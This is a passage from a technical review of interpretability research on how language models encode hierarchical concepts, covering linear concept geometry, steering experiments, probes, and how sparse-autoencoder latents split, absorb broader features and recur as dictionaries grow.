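Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. For each WordNet concept, they collected all the words below it in the hierarchy. They kept the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, seeking a direction along which the concept's words have large and nearly equal values. They report largely similar findings for the two models, and the figures below are for Gemma.

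Park and colleagues tested whether such vectors exist by fitting each one to 70% of a concept's words. The remaining 30% scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Gemma's vectors for the words in a WordNet category therefore have something in common, and a vector fitted to some of those words also picks out the others.

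They then calculated the effect of steering. Adding a vector from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. However, the standard deviation of the mammal–reptile change was 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair of one mammal and one reptile shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other, even though the average barely moved. This result also comes entirely from the log-odds formula above, so it describes the table of unembedding vectors and doesn't require running any text through the model.

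The main test measured the cosine of the angle between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. This cosine was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as the theory predicts.

### Would any set of words pass the test?

The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this geometry occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. In one of the post's plots, "sadness" seemed perpendicular to the difference between "sadness" and "joy". Park replied that the plot did not use an estimate of the "joy" vector, and found a cosine of 0.68 after estimating both vectors from the post's word lists. But Park agreed that the original experiments lacked enough baselines, and the second version of the paper added several.

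High dimension does not explain why the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent vector. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but the test subtracts the parent from the child first. If the two vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, the cosine between the difference and the parent is about −0.71. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines were far from zero.

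Set inclusion is a more serious problem. Every word under "bird" is also under "animal", and this alone can make the difference between the two concept vectors perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Suppose each category's concept vector is the average of its word vectors, and the parent category contains n words whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The parent vector then has a squared length of 1/n. Its inner product with the average of any subset of those word vectors is also 1/n, so the difference between the two averages is exactly perpendicular to the parent vector. This holds even if the words are unrelated, such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running". Park and colleagues found the same thing with shuffled vectors, which kept the set inclusion but removed the meaning.

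Another version of the test used a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's words. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. The calculation with perpendicular words gives similar values, −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. The cosines for the real vectors stay near zero because animal words missing from the parent's sample still score close to 1 on the animal vector. This version therefore measures much the same thing as the test on held-out words, and the evidence for a semantic hierarchy is the cosine gap of about 0.2 between the real and shuffled vectors.

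The paper's other geometric claim is weaker. The paper represents a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a solid whose corners are the four concept vectors. But any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, so we learn little about the concepts from the shape alone.

### The same pattern from co-occurrence

The perpendicular pattern may reflect meaning without coming from a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on vectors they built without a language model, using their fitted curve for how co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet. Like Park and colleagues, they estimated the concept vectors from 70% samples. The differences between child and parent were again nearly perpendicular to the parent, but not exactly so even without noise. When they shuffled the parents, the cosines were well away from zero.

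This result removes an argument for a dedicated mechanism but does not rule one out. The curve takes distance in the WordNet tree as its input, so the artificial vectors contain the hierarchy from the start. The rerun shows that this decay is enough to produce the pattern. A model could still learn the geometry from word statistics and then use it, which would not change the angles.

Co-occurrence also explains a result that the functional theory explains less well. In Gemma, the vectors of sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" tend to be similar, and shuffling removes this similarity. Park and colleagues attribute the similarity to the animal component that the siblings share. But in the two-dimensional example, the bird vector (2, 1) and the fish vector (2, −4) share that component and are still perpendicular, because the definition gives fish words a value of zero on the bird vector.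 The similarity in Gemma suggests that words for other animals have values somewhat above zero on the real bird vector, as one would expect if words close together in the tree have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts.

### One linear map for each level

The geometry of the unembedding vectors describes the last step of a model's computation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines the intermediate layers. It also includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which a method based on single-token words cannot handle.

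Their method approximates the computation that takes a model from a child to its parent, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan":

R(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the activation at the last token of the child's name, from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and R(s) approximates the activation for the parent at layer 21. The matrix W contains the model's derivatives, which describe how much the later activation changes when the earlier one changes slightly. Sakata and colleagues average them over eight examples.

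They estimate a separate map for each level and each domain, such as one from cities to countries and another from countries to regions. To run each map backwards, they subtract b from the parent's activation, apply an approximate inverse of W, average over the examples and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction among the children's activations, such as a "part of Japan" direction. They assign a new child to the parent whose direction has the largest inner product with the child's activation.

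The five domains are locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The training and test data come from different branches of each tree. For locations, Sakata and colleagues estimate the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test them on Asia and Africa. Memorising which cities are French would therefore not help, and the map has to capture something about how cities relate to countries in general.

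The steering test uses the same directions. To move Paris from France to Germany, it subtracts the "part of France" direction from the activation at the last token of "Paris", at every layer, and adds the "part of Germany" direction. Steering succeeds when the model gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows accuracy followed by the rate of successful steering, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy.

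| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

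Accuracy is above 0.5 in every case, but steering success ranges from 0.12 to 0.75 and is lowest for research topics and for the largest model. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues compared their directions with those of a linear classifier. For organisms, the classifier's accuracy was 0.55 and the maps' was 0.72, even though the classifier's training data included some of the test items. Steering success was 0.28 with the classifier's directions and 0.57 with theirs. Directions found from the model's derivatives seem to affect the output more than directions that only separate the labels.

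For all these scores, Sakata and colleagues used only parent-child pairs for which the model had chosen the right parent in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this kept about 90% of the items at the lowest level of the location hierarchy, but only 44% of those for research topics. The table is limited further to pairs that all four models answered correctly. This affects the results, since Llama 3.1 8B had a steering success of 0.35 for research topics on the items it answered correctly, compared with 0.12 on those in the table. The experiment thus describes how models store the hierarchical relations they get right, but can't show how much of a taxonomy they have learned.

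### Errors at one level and not at another

The averages in the table combine levels of very different difficulty. The filtered location data for Llama 3.1 8B contain five continents, 22 regions and 168 countries, so a random guess is right 20% of the time for a continent and 0.6% for a country. Sakata and colleagues correct for this difference when they score each depth separately. Without the correction, the broad levels would look better only because they offer fewer choices.

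Individual errors also differ by level. The maps placed Leping, a Chinese city, in the wrong country, India, but in the correct region, Eastern Asia, and continent, Asia. They placed the New York Times Company among consumer goods companies instead of media companies, but still correctly among companies. In both cases only the narrow category is wrong, as one would expect if broad distinctions are stronger. But the opposite also occurred. The maps correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans, but then placed it among the fish. They correctly assigned a topic about information retrieval to information systems and computer science, but then assigned it to the social sciences.

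The levels are therefore not strictly nested in the maps' outputs, since India is not in Eastern Asia and no cetacean is a fish. We would not expect this result from a model that stored "dolphin" as a mammal with refinements, as Park and colleagues describe. However, the problem may lie in the maps, because each level has its own map and the method does not force their outputs to agree. The filter also suggests this, because it kept only pairs for which the model had chosen the correct parent. Llama 3.1 8B could apparently pick the right category when asked, even though a linear map of its activations produced the wrong one.

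### Separate subspaces with a similar layout

Sakata and colleagues also asked how much of the activation space the hierarchy occupies. When they limited the inverse of W to different numbers of dimensions, the scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have between 3,072 and 5,120. They conclude that hierarchical information lies in a relatively small subspace. The low number may partly result from the method, because inverting a matrix magnifies its weakest and noisiest dimensions. Some limit would therefore improve the scores even if the information were spread more widely.

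The subspace depends on the domain. A map estimated on one domain often still classified items from another fairly well, but steering with its directions was far less successful there, and for some pairs of domains it almost never worked. The dimensions the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within one. These results show no sign of a general "level" direction that would separate both countries from continents and species from families.

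The layout inside the subspaces looks more alike. In plots of the main dimensions, concept vectors form clusters by branch, such as Africa and Asia, and often separate by depth within a branch. Sakata and colleagues used persistent homology to compare these shapes without matching individual points. This method draws a growing ball around each point and records the radius at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains, and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a collection of ordinary nouns, such as those from film reviews or programming questions.

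A weakness of that comparison is that the two kinds of points were processed differently. The points for the hierarchical domains are concept vectors that have been put through a low-rank map, averaged and rescaled to length 1, while the points for the ordinary nouns are activations taken directly from the model. The hierarchical domains may resemble each other simply because their points went through the same processing. A fairer baseline would use unrelated nouns, sorted into arbitrary groups and put through the same steps.

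### Which of two terms is broader

Matching a child concept to its parent does not require knowing which is broader. A direction linking "robin" to "bird" could reflect a mere association, like the one between a robin and its nest. Diera and Scherp (2026) studied the relation itself in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* by training linear probes to sort ordered pairs of words into five classes. The second word could be a hypernym of the first ("dog", "animal"), a hyponym ("dog", "beagle"), a synonym, an antonym or unrelated. They took 1,000 pairs of each kind from WordNet and placed them in neutral sentences, such as one stating that the two words are connected. No word appeared in both the training and the test data.

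In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' best-layer accuracy was 0.75 for hypernyms and 0.84 for hyponyms. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was 0.54 and 0.58. Guessing among five equally frequent classes would give 0.20. The best layer varied, and most of the signal was spread over the middle of the network, so these models have no particular layer for is-a relations.

A probe might separate hypernyms from hyponyms without detecting which term is broader. The data contain no pair in both orders, so the words in the two classes could differ in ways unrelated to direction, such as how common they are. Reversing the pairs tests for this. When "dog, animal" becomes "animal, dog", the correct answer changes from hypernym to hyponym but the words stay the same, so a probe that relies only on which words are present will give the same answer as before. A probe whose answer changes must be sensitive to word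 order, but it might still be comparing how general the two words are without detecting whether one falls under the other. Pairs that combine a narrow term with a broad but unrelated one, such as "dog, furniture", would reveal this.

Diera and Scherp also found a difference between hypernymy and hyponymy. Using a sparse autoencoder, they picked the latents that mattered most to the probe for each relation, at most 1% of a dictionary of 32,768. Inserting the hypernym latents into sentences with unrelated words readily made the probe classify the words as a hypernym pair, but setting those latents to zero in real hypernym pairs did little to remove that classification. The hyponym classification was easy both to produce and to remove. They infer that models encode hypernymy redundantly and hyponymy in a few compact features. The effects were reliable only in Llama 3.1 8B. They were all changes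 in the probe's classification, and Diera and Scherp make no claim about the words the model predicts.

### Reading a category and changing it

A linear readout can recover information that a model does not use, and the results of Sakata and colleagues suggest that this gap can be large. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified the parents of organisms with an accuracy of 0.80, but steering along the same directions succeeded in only 12% of cases. Some maps also transferred between domains for classification but not for steering.

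A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, which shows that the direction affects the output, whatever labels the researchers used to find it. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the intervention on Qwen3 14B may have failed because the model may not encode the relevant information linearly. The edit may also have been too weak. It changed only the last token of the child's name, so another possibility is that the model drew on other tokens.

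Even the successful edits leave the question of granularity partly open. One edit moved Silvassa, an Indian town, to Japan, and another turned the baseball player Hank Aaron into a soccer player. India and Japan are both in Asia, and baseball and soccer players are both athletes, but the score compares only the probabilities of the old and new parent, so it doesn't record whether the model would still place Silvassa in Asia. Park and colleagues' definition suggests the missing test for a running model. Strengthening "Asia" should leave the odds between India and Japan unchanged, and replacing India with Japan should leave "Asia" as likely as before. A model that passed both checks would have a broad and a narrow level that can be adjusted separately.

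## What changes when the dictionary gets larger

The studies of geometry start from categories that researchers supply, such as WordNet's animals or a list of countries. Sparse autoencoders learn from a model's activations without such categories. Researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations, so any difference in the level of detail comes from the dictionary. It is harder to tell whether a larger dictionary's extra latents correspond to finer concepts in the model or only divide its activations more finely.

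### One base64 latent becomes three

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their best-known example is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, which was active on all such text. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together covered the same text, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more latents for it.

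One of the three latents is active mainly on letters. Another is active mainly on digits, and it raises the probability of a further digit much less than that of other base64 characters. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two adjacent digits would form one token, so a single-digit token is usually followed by something other than a digit. They were puzzled by the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained strings that decode to readable text, unlike those of the other two.

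Nobody was looking for this distinction, and a probe trained on base64 labels would not have found it. Two of the three latents depend on the characters in a token and the third on what the whole string encodes, so they aren't kinds of base64 in the way that robins and wrens are kinds of bird.

Finer latents also had different effects on the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in machine learning text, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". The finer latents' effects match the contexts in which they are active. This is decent evidence for those latents, at least in a one-layer model, because the dictionaries were trained only to rebuild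 activations, without information about the model's output.

### San Francisco, earthquakes and errors in code

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Many latents in the larger two were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table gives the number of live latents, calculated from the reported shares, and the number of latents for San Francisco.

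| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

The larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and no nearby latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related. The number of live latents and the number of San Francisco latents both grew about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest. If every latent had split at that rate, none would have been left for earthquakes, so the rate must vary a great deal between concepts.

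Broad latents also occur in very large dictionaries. One latent in the million-latent dictionary was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, array overflow and adding a string to a number. It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues suspect that other latents represent particular kinds of error. If so, the same dictionary contains both a general concept of a code error and more specific ones.

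A dictionary's size predicts fairly well how rare a concept can be and still have its own latent. Templeton and colleagues checked this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live latents.

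Narrow concepts are usually rarer than broad ones, since every mention of a robin is also a mention of a bird. Larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, so their latents should be narrower on average. Because this depends on frequency rather than taxonomy, a common element such as gold should get a latent at a much smaller dictionary size than a rare one such as thulium. A dictionary's level of detail therefore depends on what people write about. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the dictionary's training data or the one in the model's, because the two datasets were very similar.

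### Why a missing latent does not show a missing concept

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five most active latents on the phrase's last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. This method would miss a borough's latent that ranked sixth, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

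A model can also represent a concept by combining several broader ones. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The same could hold for a borough, in which case the reconstructed activation would still represent the borough even though the dictionary has no latent dedicated to it.

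The information may also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The three dictionaries trained on Claude left up to 35% of the variance in its activations unexplained.

A dictionary can also miss concepts that matter to the model. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". At one point in the network, the activations carry both the name that should come next (Mary) and the repeated name (John), and removing either changes the model's output by about the same amount. Yet across a wide range of sizes and penalties, the dictionaries had latents for many individual names in Mary's role but few for names in John's. The vectors for Mary's role were slightly longer. When Makelov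 and colleagues shrank them, more latents for names in John's role appeared, so a small difference in length was enough to hide a concept that the model was using.

### Matching latents across dictionaries

To say that one latent "became" three, researchers need a way to match latents between separately trained dictionaries. In one method, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two latents' activation values, first on the tokens where one was active and then on the tokens where the other was. They kept the higher score and linked the pair if it exceeded about 0.4. Using the higher score matters for splitting because a latent for digits in base64 is inactive on most tokens that activate the general base64 latent, but the general latent is active on nearly all of the digit latent's tokens.

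The links did not form a tree. A fine latent could connect to several coarse ones, so some concepts merged while others split.

The other method compares the latents' decoder vectors, which are the directions the latents add to the reconstruction, and needs no text. In dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, Leask and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely for pairs with a cosine above 0.5 (R² = 0.87). The methods can still disagree about siblings. For example, the letter and digit latents for base64 are mostly active on different tokens, but their decoder vectors should be similar because both latents predict much the same tokens.

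In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) matched latents across three dictionaries, ranging from 3,072 to 9,216 latents, using their decoder vectors. They trained the dictionaries on embeddings of scientific abstracts, so the results describe whole texts rather than tokens in context. Some latents recurred almost unchanged from one size to the next, and others covered part of their nearest match's topic. A few had little in common with any latent in the smaller dictionary.

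O'Neill and colleagues also looked for broad and narrow latents within a single dictionary. They called a broad latent (the parent) and its narrower relatives (the children) a feature family. For astronomy, a parent and a child were active together about 11 times as often as two children of the same parent in the smallest dictionary, and 7 times as often in the largest. For computer science, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. The procedure always drew links from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one, so it would have produced parents and children from almost any data. The ratio is better evidence, and it suggests that topics in astronomy do form levels inside one dictionary.

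### Stitching two dictionaries together

Matching shows which latents are similar, but not whether a latent without a match adds anything. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between dictionaries, which they call stitching. A reconstruction is a sum over the active latents, so they could add a latent from a large dictionary to a small one by adding its term to the sum. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information that the small dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the small dictionary already had this information and the sum now includes it twice.

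They tried this on GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, and found that the effect depended on how similar a latent was to its nearest counterpart. Adding a latent usually helped if this cosine similarity was below about 0.7 and usually hurt if it was above. They called latents below the threshold novel latents and those above it reconstruction latents. This rule classed 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) as novel.

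One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the small dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text that activated this latent, the small dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the large dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the small dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference between the two dictionaries' errors.

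Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked all pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps almost always reduced the number of latents active at once, so the larger dictionary used part of its extra capacity to describe the same information more sparsely.

The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. The rule counts a vector with a cosine of 0.69 to an existing one as novel, although nearly half of its squared length is in that direction. For dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the cutoff was 0.4 instead of 0.7. The percentage of novel latents therefore depends on the model and the threshold, but the improvement in reconstruction is measured directly.

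### Blue squares and the parts of Einstein

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the small dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each by its own direction. A dictionary with six latents can represent a blue square with two active latents, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so only one has to be active.

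The usual sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, two separate latents, each with a value of 1, incur a total penalty of 2. A single latent that points along their sum rebuilds the activation equally well with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the model computes colour and shape separately. This is a reason to doubt that a narrower latent is always closer to what the model represents.

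To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The first had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE was trained to rebuild each latent's vector from about four of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for Android, the operating system, broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

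A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the other four were random, so the model did not have to distinguish between similar latents, such as those for Einstein and another German physicist. The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of ordinary dictionaries of comparable size.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. "Famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so what distinguishes Einstein may be in the other 45%. A narrow concept can also contain broader ones without being just a combination of them. In Park and colleagues' geometry, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement. A meta-SAE could find the animal part in a bird latent, but that would not show that the model lacks a concept of birds.

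### Are any of these units the model's own?

These results bear on a dispute about whether a model has true units, which Leask and colleagues call canonical. A canonical set would be unique and complete, and none of its units could be divided into smaller ones.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise clusters of them. If so, the finest latents are the real ones, splitting should stop once the dictionary is large enough, and separate training runs should find the same latents. Nobody has yet seen splitting stop. The largest dictionary on Claude still lacked latents for many boroughs, so the fact that 65% of its latents were dead is weak evidence of saturation. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

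If the real units are instead a smaller set of atoms, like the six colours and shapes, fine latents should break down into parts that many of them share. The meta-SAE results fit this, and so does the model's knowledge of boroughs that have no latent of their own. But a small dictionary is not a list of those atoms, because it misses information that the novel latents in larger dictionaries capture. Leask and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries contain combinations, but they do not claim that their meta-latents are indivisible.

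A model may also have no privileged level of detail. If so, the best dictionary size should depend on the purpose. Leask and colleagues found this when they used single latents to classify text. Accuracy rose and fell with dictionary size in different ways across eight datasets. But the same result would occur if the model had real features at several levels and each dictionary captured only some of them. This is plausible because the largest dictionaries in Peng and colleagues' experiments with nested categories recovered broad and narrow concepts together.

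The evidence against the first view is therefore stronger for dictionaries than for the model itself. No dictionary size tested so far gives a complete list of indivisible units, and the sparsity penalty explains why adding latents alone may never produce one. Whether the model has such units is still open, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain.

### Splits without a meaning

The splits of base64 and San Francisco produce latents that a person can name, but Makelov and colleagues found splits that don't. In their sentences about Mary and John, either the name that should come next or the repeated name appears first, so the name order has exactly two values. Dictionaries trained on such sentences often divided this order among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same order, and these sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. Makelov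 and colleagues call this over-splitting.

Chance in training does not fully explain the effect, since dictionaries trained from different starting weights or on different sentences produced latents that were more alike than expected by chance. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a toy model whose data form two round clouds of points. The natural dictionary has two latents, one for each cloud, but a dictionary with enough suitably random latents had a lower total loss, at any strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. This is probably because two latents can capture little more than the centres of the clouds, while extra latents also capture some of the scatter around them.

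This weakens the case for treating every split as a discovery. A property with two values has no finer kinds, yet the training objective can favour splitting it further. Makelov and colleagues add that the dictionary has not necessarily failed, because name order may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activations. Even so, a researcher who counted these latents would greatly overestimate how many concepts of name order the model has.

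### Features that vary continuously

Splitting also has no natural end if a feature is continuous. The days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2's activations, have seven values, so a dictionary could stop at seven latents. But suppose that a model places the time of day on a circle of radius 1, where any position is possible. If a dictionary has n evenly spaced latents for it and only one may be active at a time, the average squared error is at best

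E(n) = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

The error is 0.18 for four latents, 0.05 for eight, 0.013 for 16 and 0.003 for 32. Each doubling reduces it to about a quarter, but never to zero, so dividing the circle into shorter arcs always lowers it further. None of the arcs is a more natural unit than the others.

If two latents can be active at once, four latents that point up, down, left and right can rebuild every position on the circle without error. Their values add up to 1.27 on average, however, while those of two neighbours out of 32 add up to only about 1, so spreading more latents around the circle still lowers the sparsity penalty. For a feature like this, the number of latents reflects how finely the dictionary divides the circle, not how many concepts the model has.

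Leask and colleagues cite work on weekdays in which a cluster of latents together rebuilt the circle, so the cluster matches the model's representation better than any single latent does. We might recognise a continuous feature by checking which latents are active together. Latents for neighbouring arcs should often be active together, while latents for separate kinds rarely should. The astronomy families of O'Neill and colleagues look like separate kinds by this standard, since their children seldom occurred together.

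A concept may also have to be split because of its shape. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that belong to it. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate several such latents at once form a convex region, one without dents or gaps. Suppose ducks lie at positions 0 and 2 on a line and swans at 1. Any interval that contains both groups of ducks also contains the swans, so no set of latents active together can pick out all the ducks without the swans.

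Two latents could each cover the ducks at one end, but then neither would represent ducks as a whole. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can reduce the mixing of meanings in a latent but does not solve the problem in every case, especially when a narrow concept has to be separated from the rest of its parent concept. Their theorems cover which concepts latents could represent, but not which ones training will find.

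### Do the same latents come back?

If latents correspond to features of the model, a dictionary retrained from different starting weights should contain them too. Bricken and colleagues ran a harder test by comparing dictionaries for two separately trained one-layer models. The median correlation between the activity of a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size on GPT-2 Small and found that 94% of the latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

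Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) got lower numbers in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, keeping only the k most active latents on each token. For each k, they did three runs that differed only in their starting weights, and called a latent stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs.

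| k | Stable latents | Dead latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse at k = 256, because just 16% of the live ones were stable. An activation in this model has 512 entries, so a description with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and many different sets of latents may describe the activation equally well. Stability also rose with longer training. Of the latents that were clearly stable or clearly unstable at k = 64, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A latent may therefore fail to reappear because the dictionary needed more training or a lower k.

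Latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were also more stable. Lim and colleagues measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where each latent ends up. When they compared one stable and one unstable latent at k = 64, they could identify the stable one 82% of the time from crowding alone, but only 61% of the time from frequency of activation. The matched latents were similar in activity as well as direction. In the most crowded tenth, the median correlation between a latent's activity and that of its match was 0.95.

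Split latents tend to lie close together, so this is some evidence that clusters of them are not arbitrary cuts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because all runs received the training text in the same order, which may have led to cuts in the same places. Lim and colleagues also kept the dictionary at 16 times the width of each model's activations, so their results don't show whether latents become less stable as a dictionary grows and its latents split.

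## Why broad concepts go missing from dictionaries, and dictionaries built with several levels

A larger dictionary sometimes replaces a broad latent with narrower ones, and sometimes keeps the broad latent but with exceptions. For example, a latent for birds may stop responding to robins because the dictionary now has a separate latent for them. Researchers call this feature absorption. It is easy to overlook because the bird latent's top examples all look right, and the examples on which a latent is active don't show the ones it misses.

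### Why training favours a gap in the broad latent

Suppose 100 tokens refer to birds, and 10 of them refer to robins. The model represents "bird" by a direction b and what distinguishes robins from other birds by a direction r, where b and r are perpendicular unit vectors. Its activation is then b on the 90 tokens for other birds and b + r on the 10 robin tokens.

A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct these activations exactly in two ways. In the first, the latents have the directions b and r. The bird latent is active on 100 tokens and the robin latent on 10, or 110 times in total. In the second, the robin latent has the direction b + r. It can reconstruct the robin tokens alone, so the bird latent can stay at zero on them, and the total falls to 100. A penalty on active latents therefore favours the second solution, in which the bird latent is inactive on 10% of the bird tokens.

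Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that a smooth path leads from the first solution to the second. They describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1:

bird latent: encoder b − δr, decoder b

robin latent: encoder r, decoder r + δb

On a robin token, the bird latent has the value 1 − δ and the robin latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)b + (r + δb), which equals b + r for every δ. Over all 100 tokens, the latents' values sum to 110 − 10δ, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, and ordinary training can reach full absorption gradually. The proof allows the robin latent's decoder vector to grow longer. If decoder vectors must have length 1, as in many designs, the robin latent needs a value of √2 at full absorption, and the total falls only to about 104, which is still less than the 110 without absorption.

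The argument requires that the narrower concept never occur without the broader one, as robins never occur without birds. This is true of every is-a pair. Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four features and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, training recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared between those two and did not affect the other features.

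Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the broad feature varied slightly, its latent had a value of about 0.2 instead of 1 when both features were present, and dropped to zero where the broad feature was weak. When the narrow feature occurred without the broad one in 5% of cases, the value was 0.67. Absorption therefore also affects pairs that only approximate a hierarchy, though less severely.

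The gaps probably appear first for common concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts get their own latents at smaller dictionary sizes than rare ones. If that holds for birds, a general bird latent should stop responding to robins before it stops responding to wrens, which are mentioned less often. In a very large dictionary, it might respond mainly to species too rare to have their own latents.

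### The first-letter test

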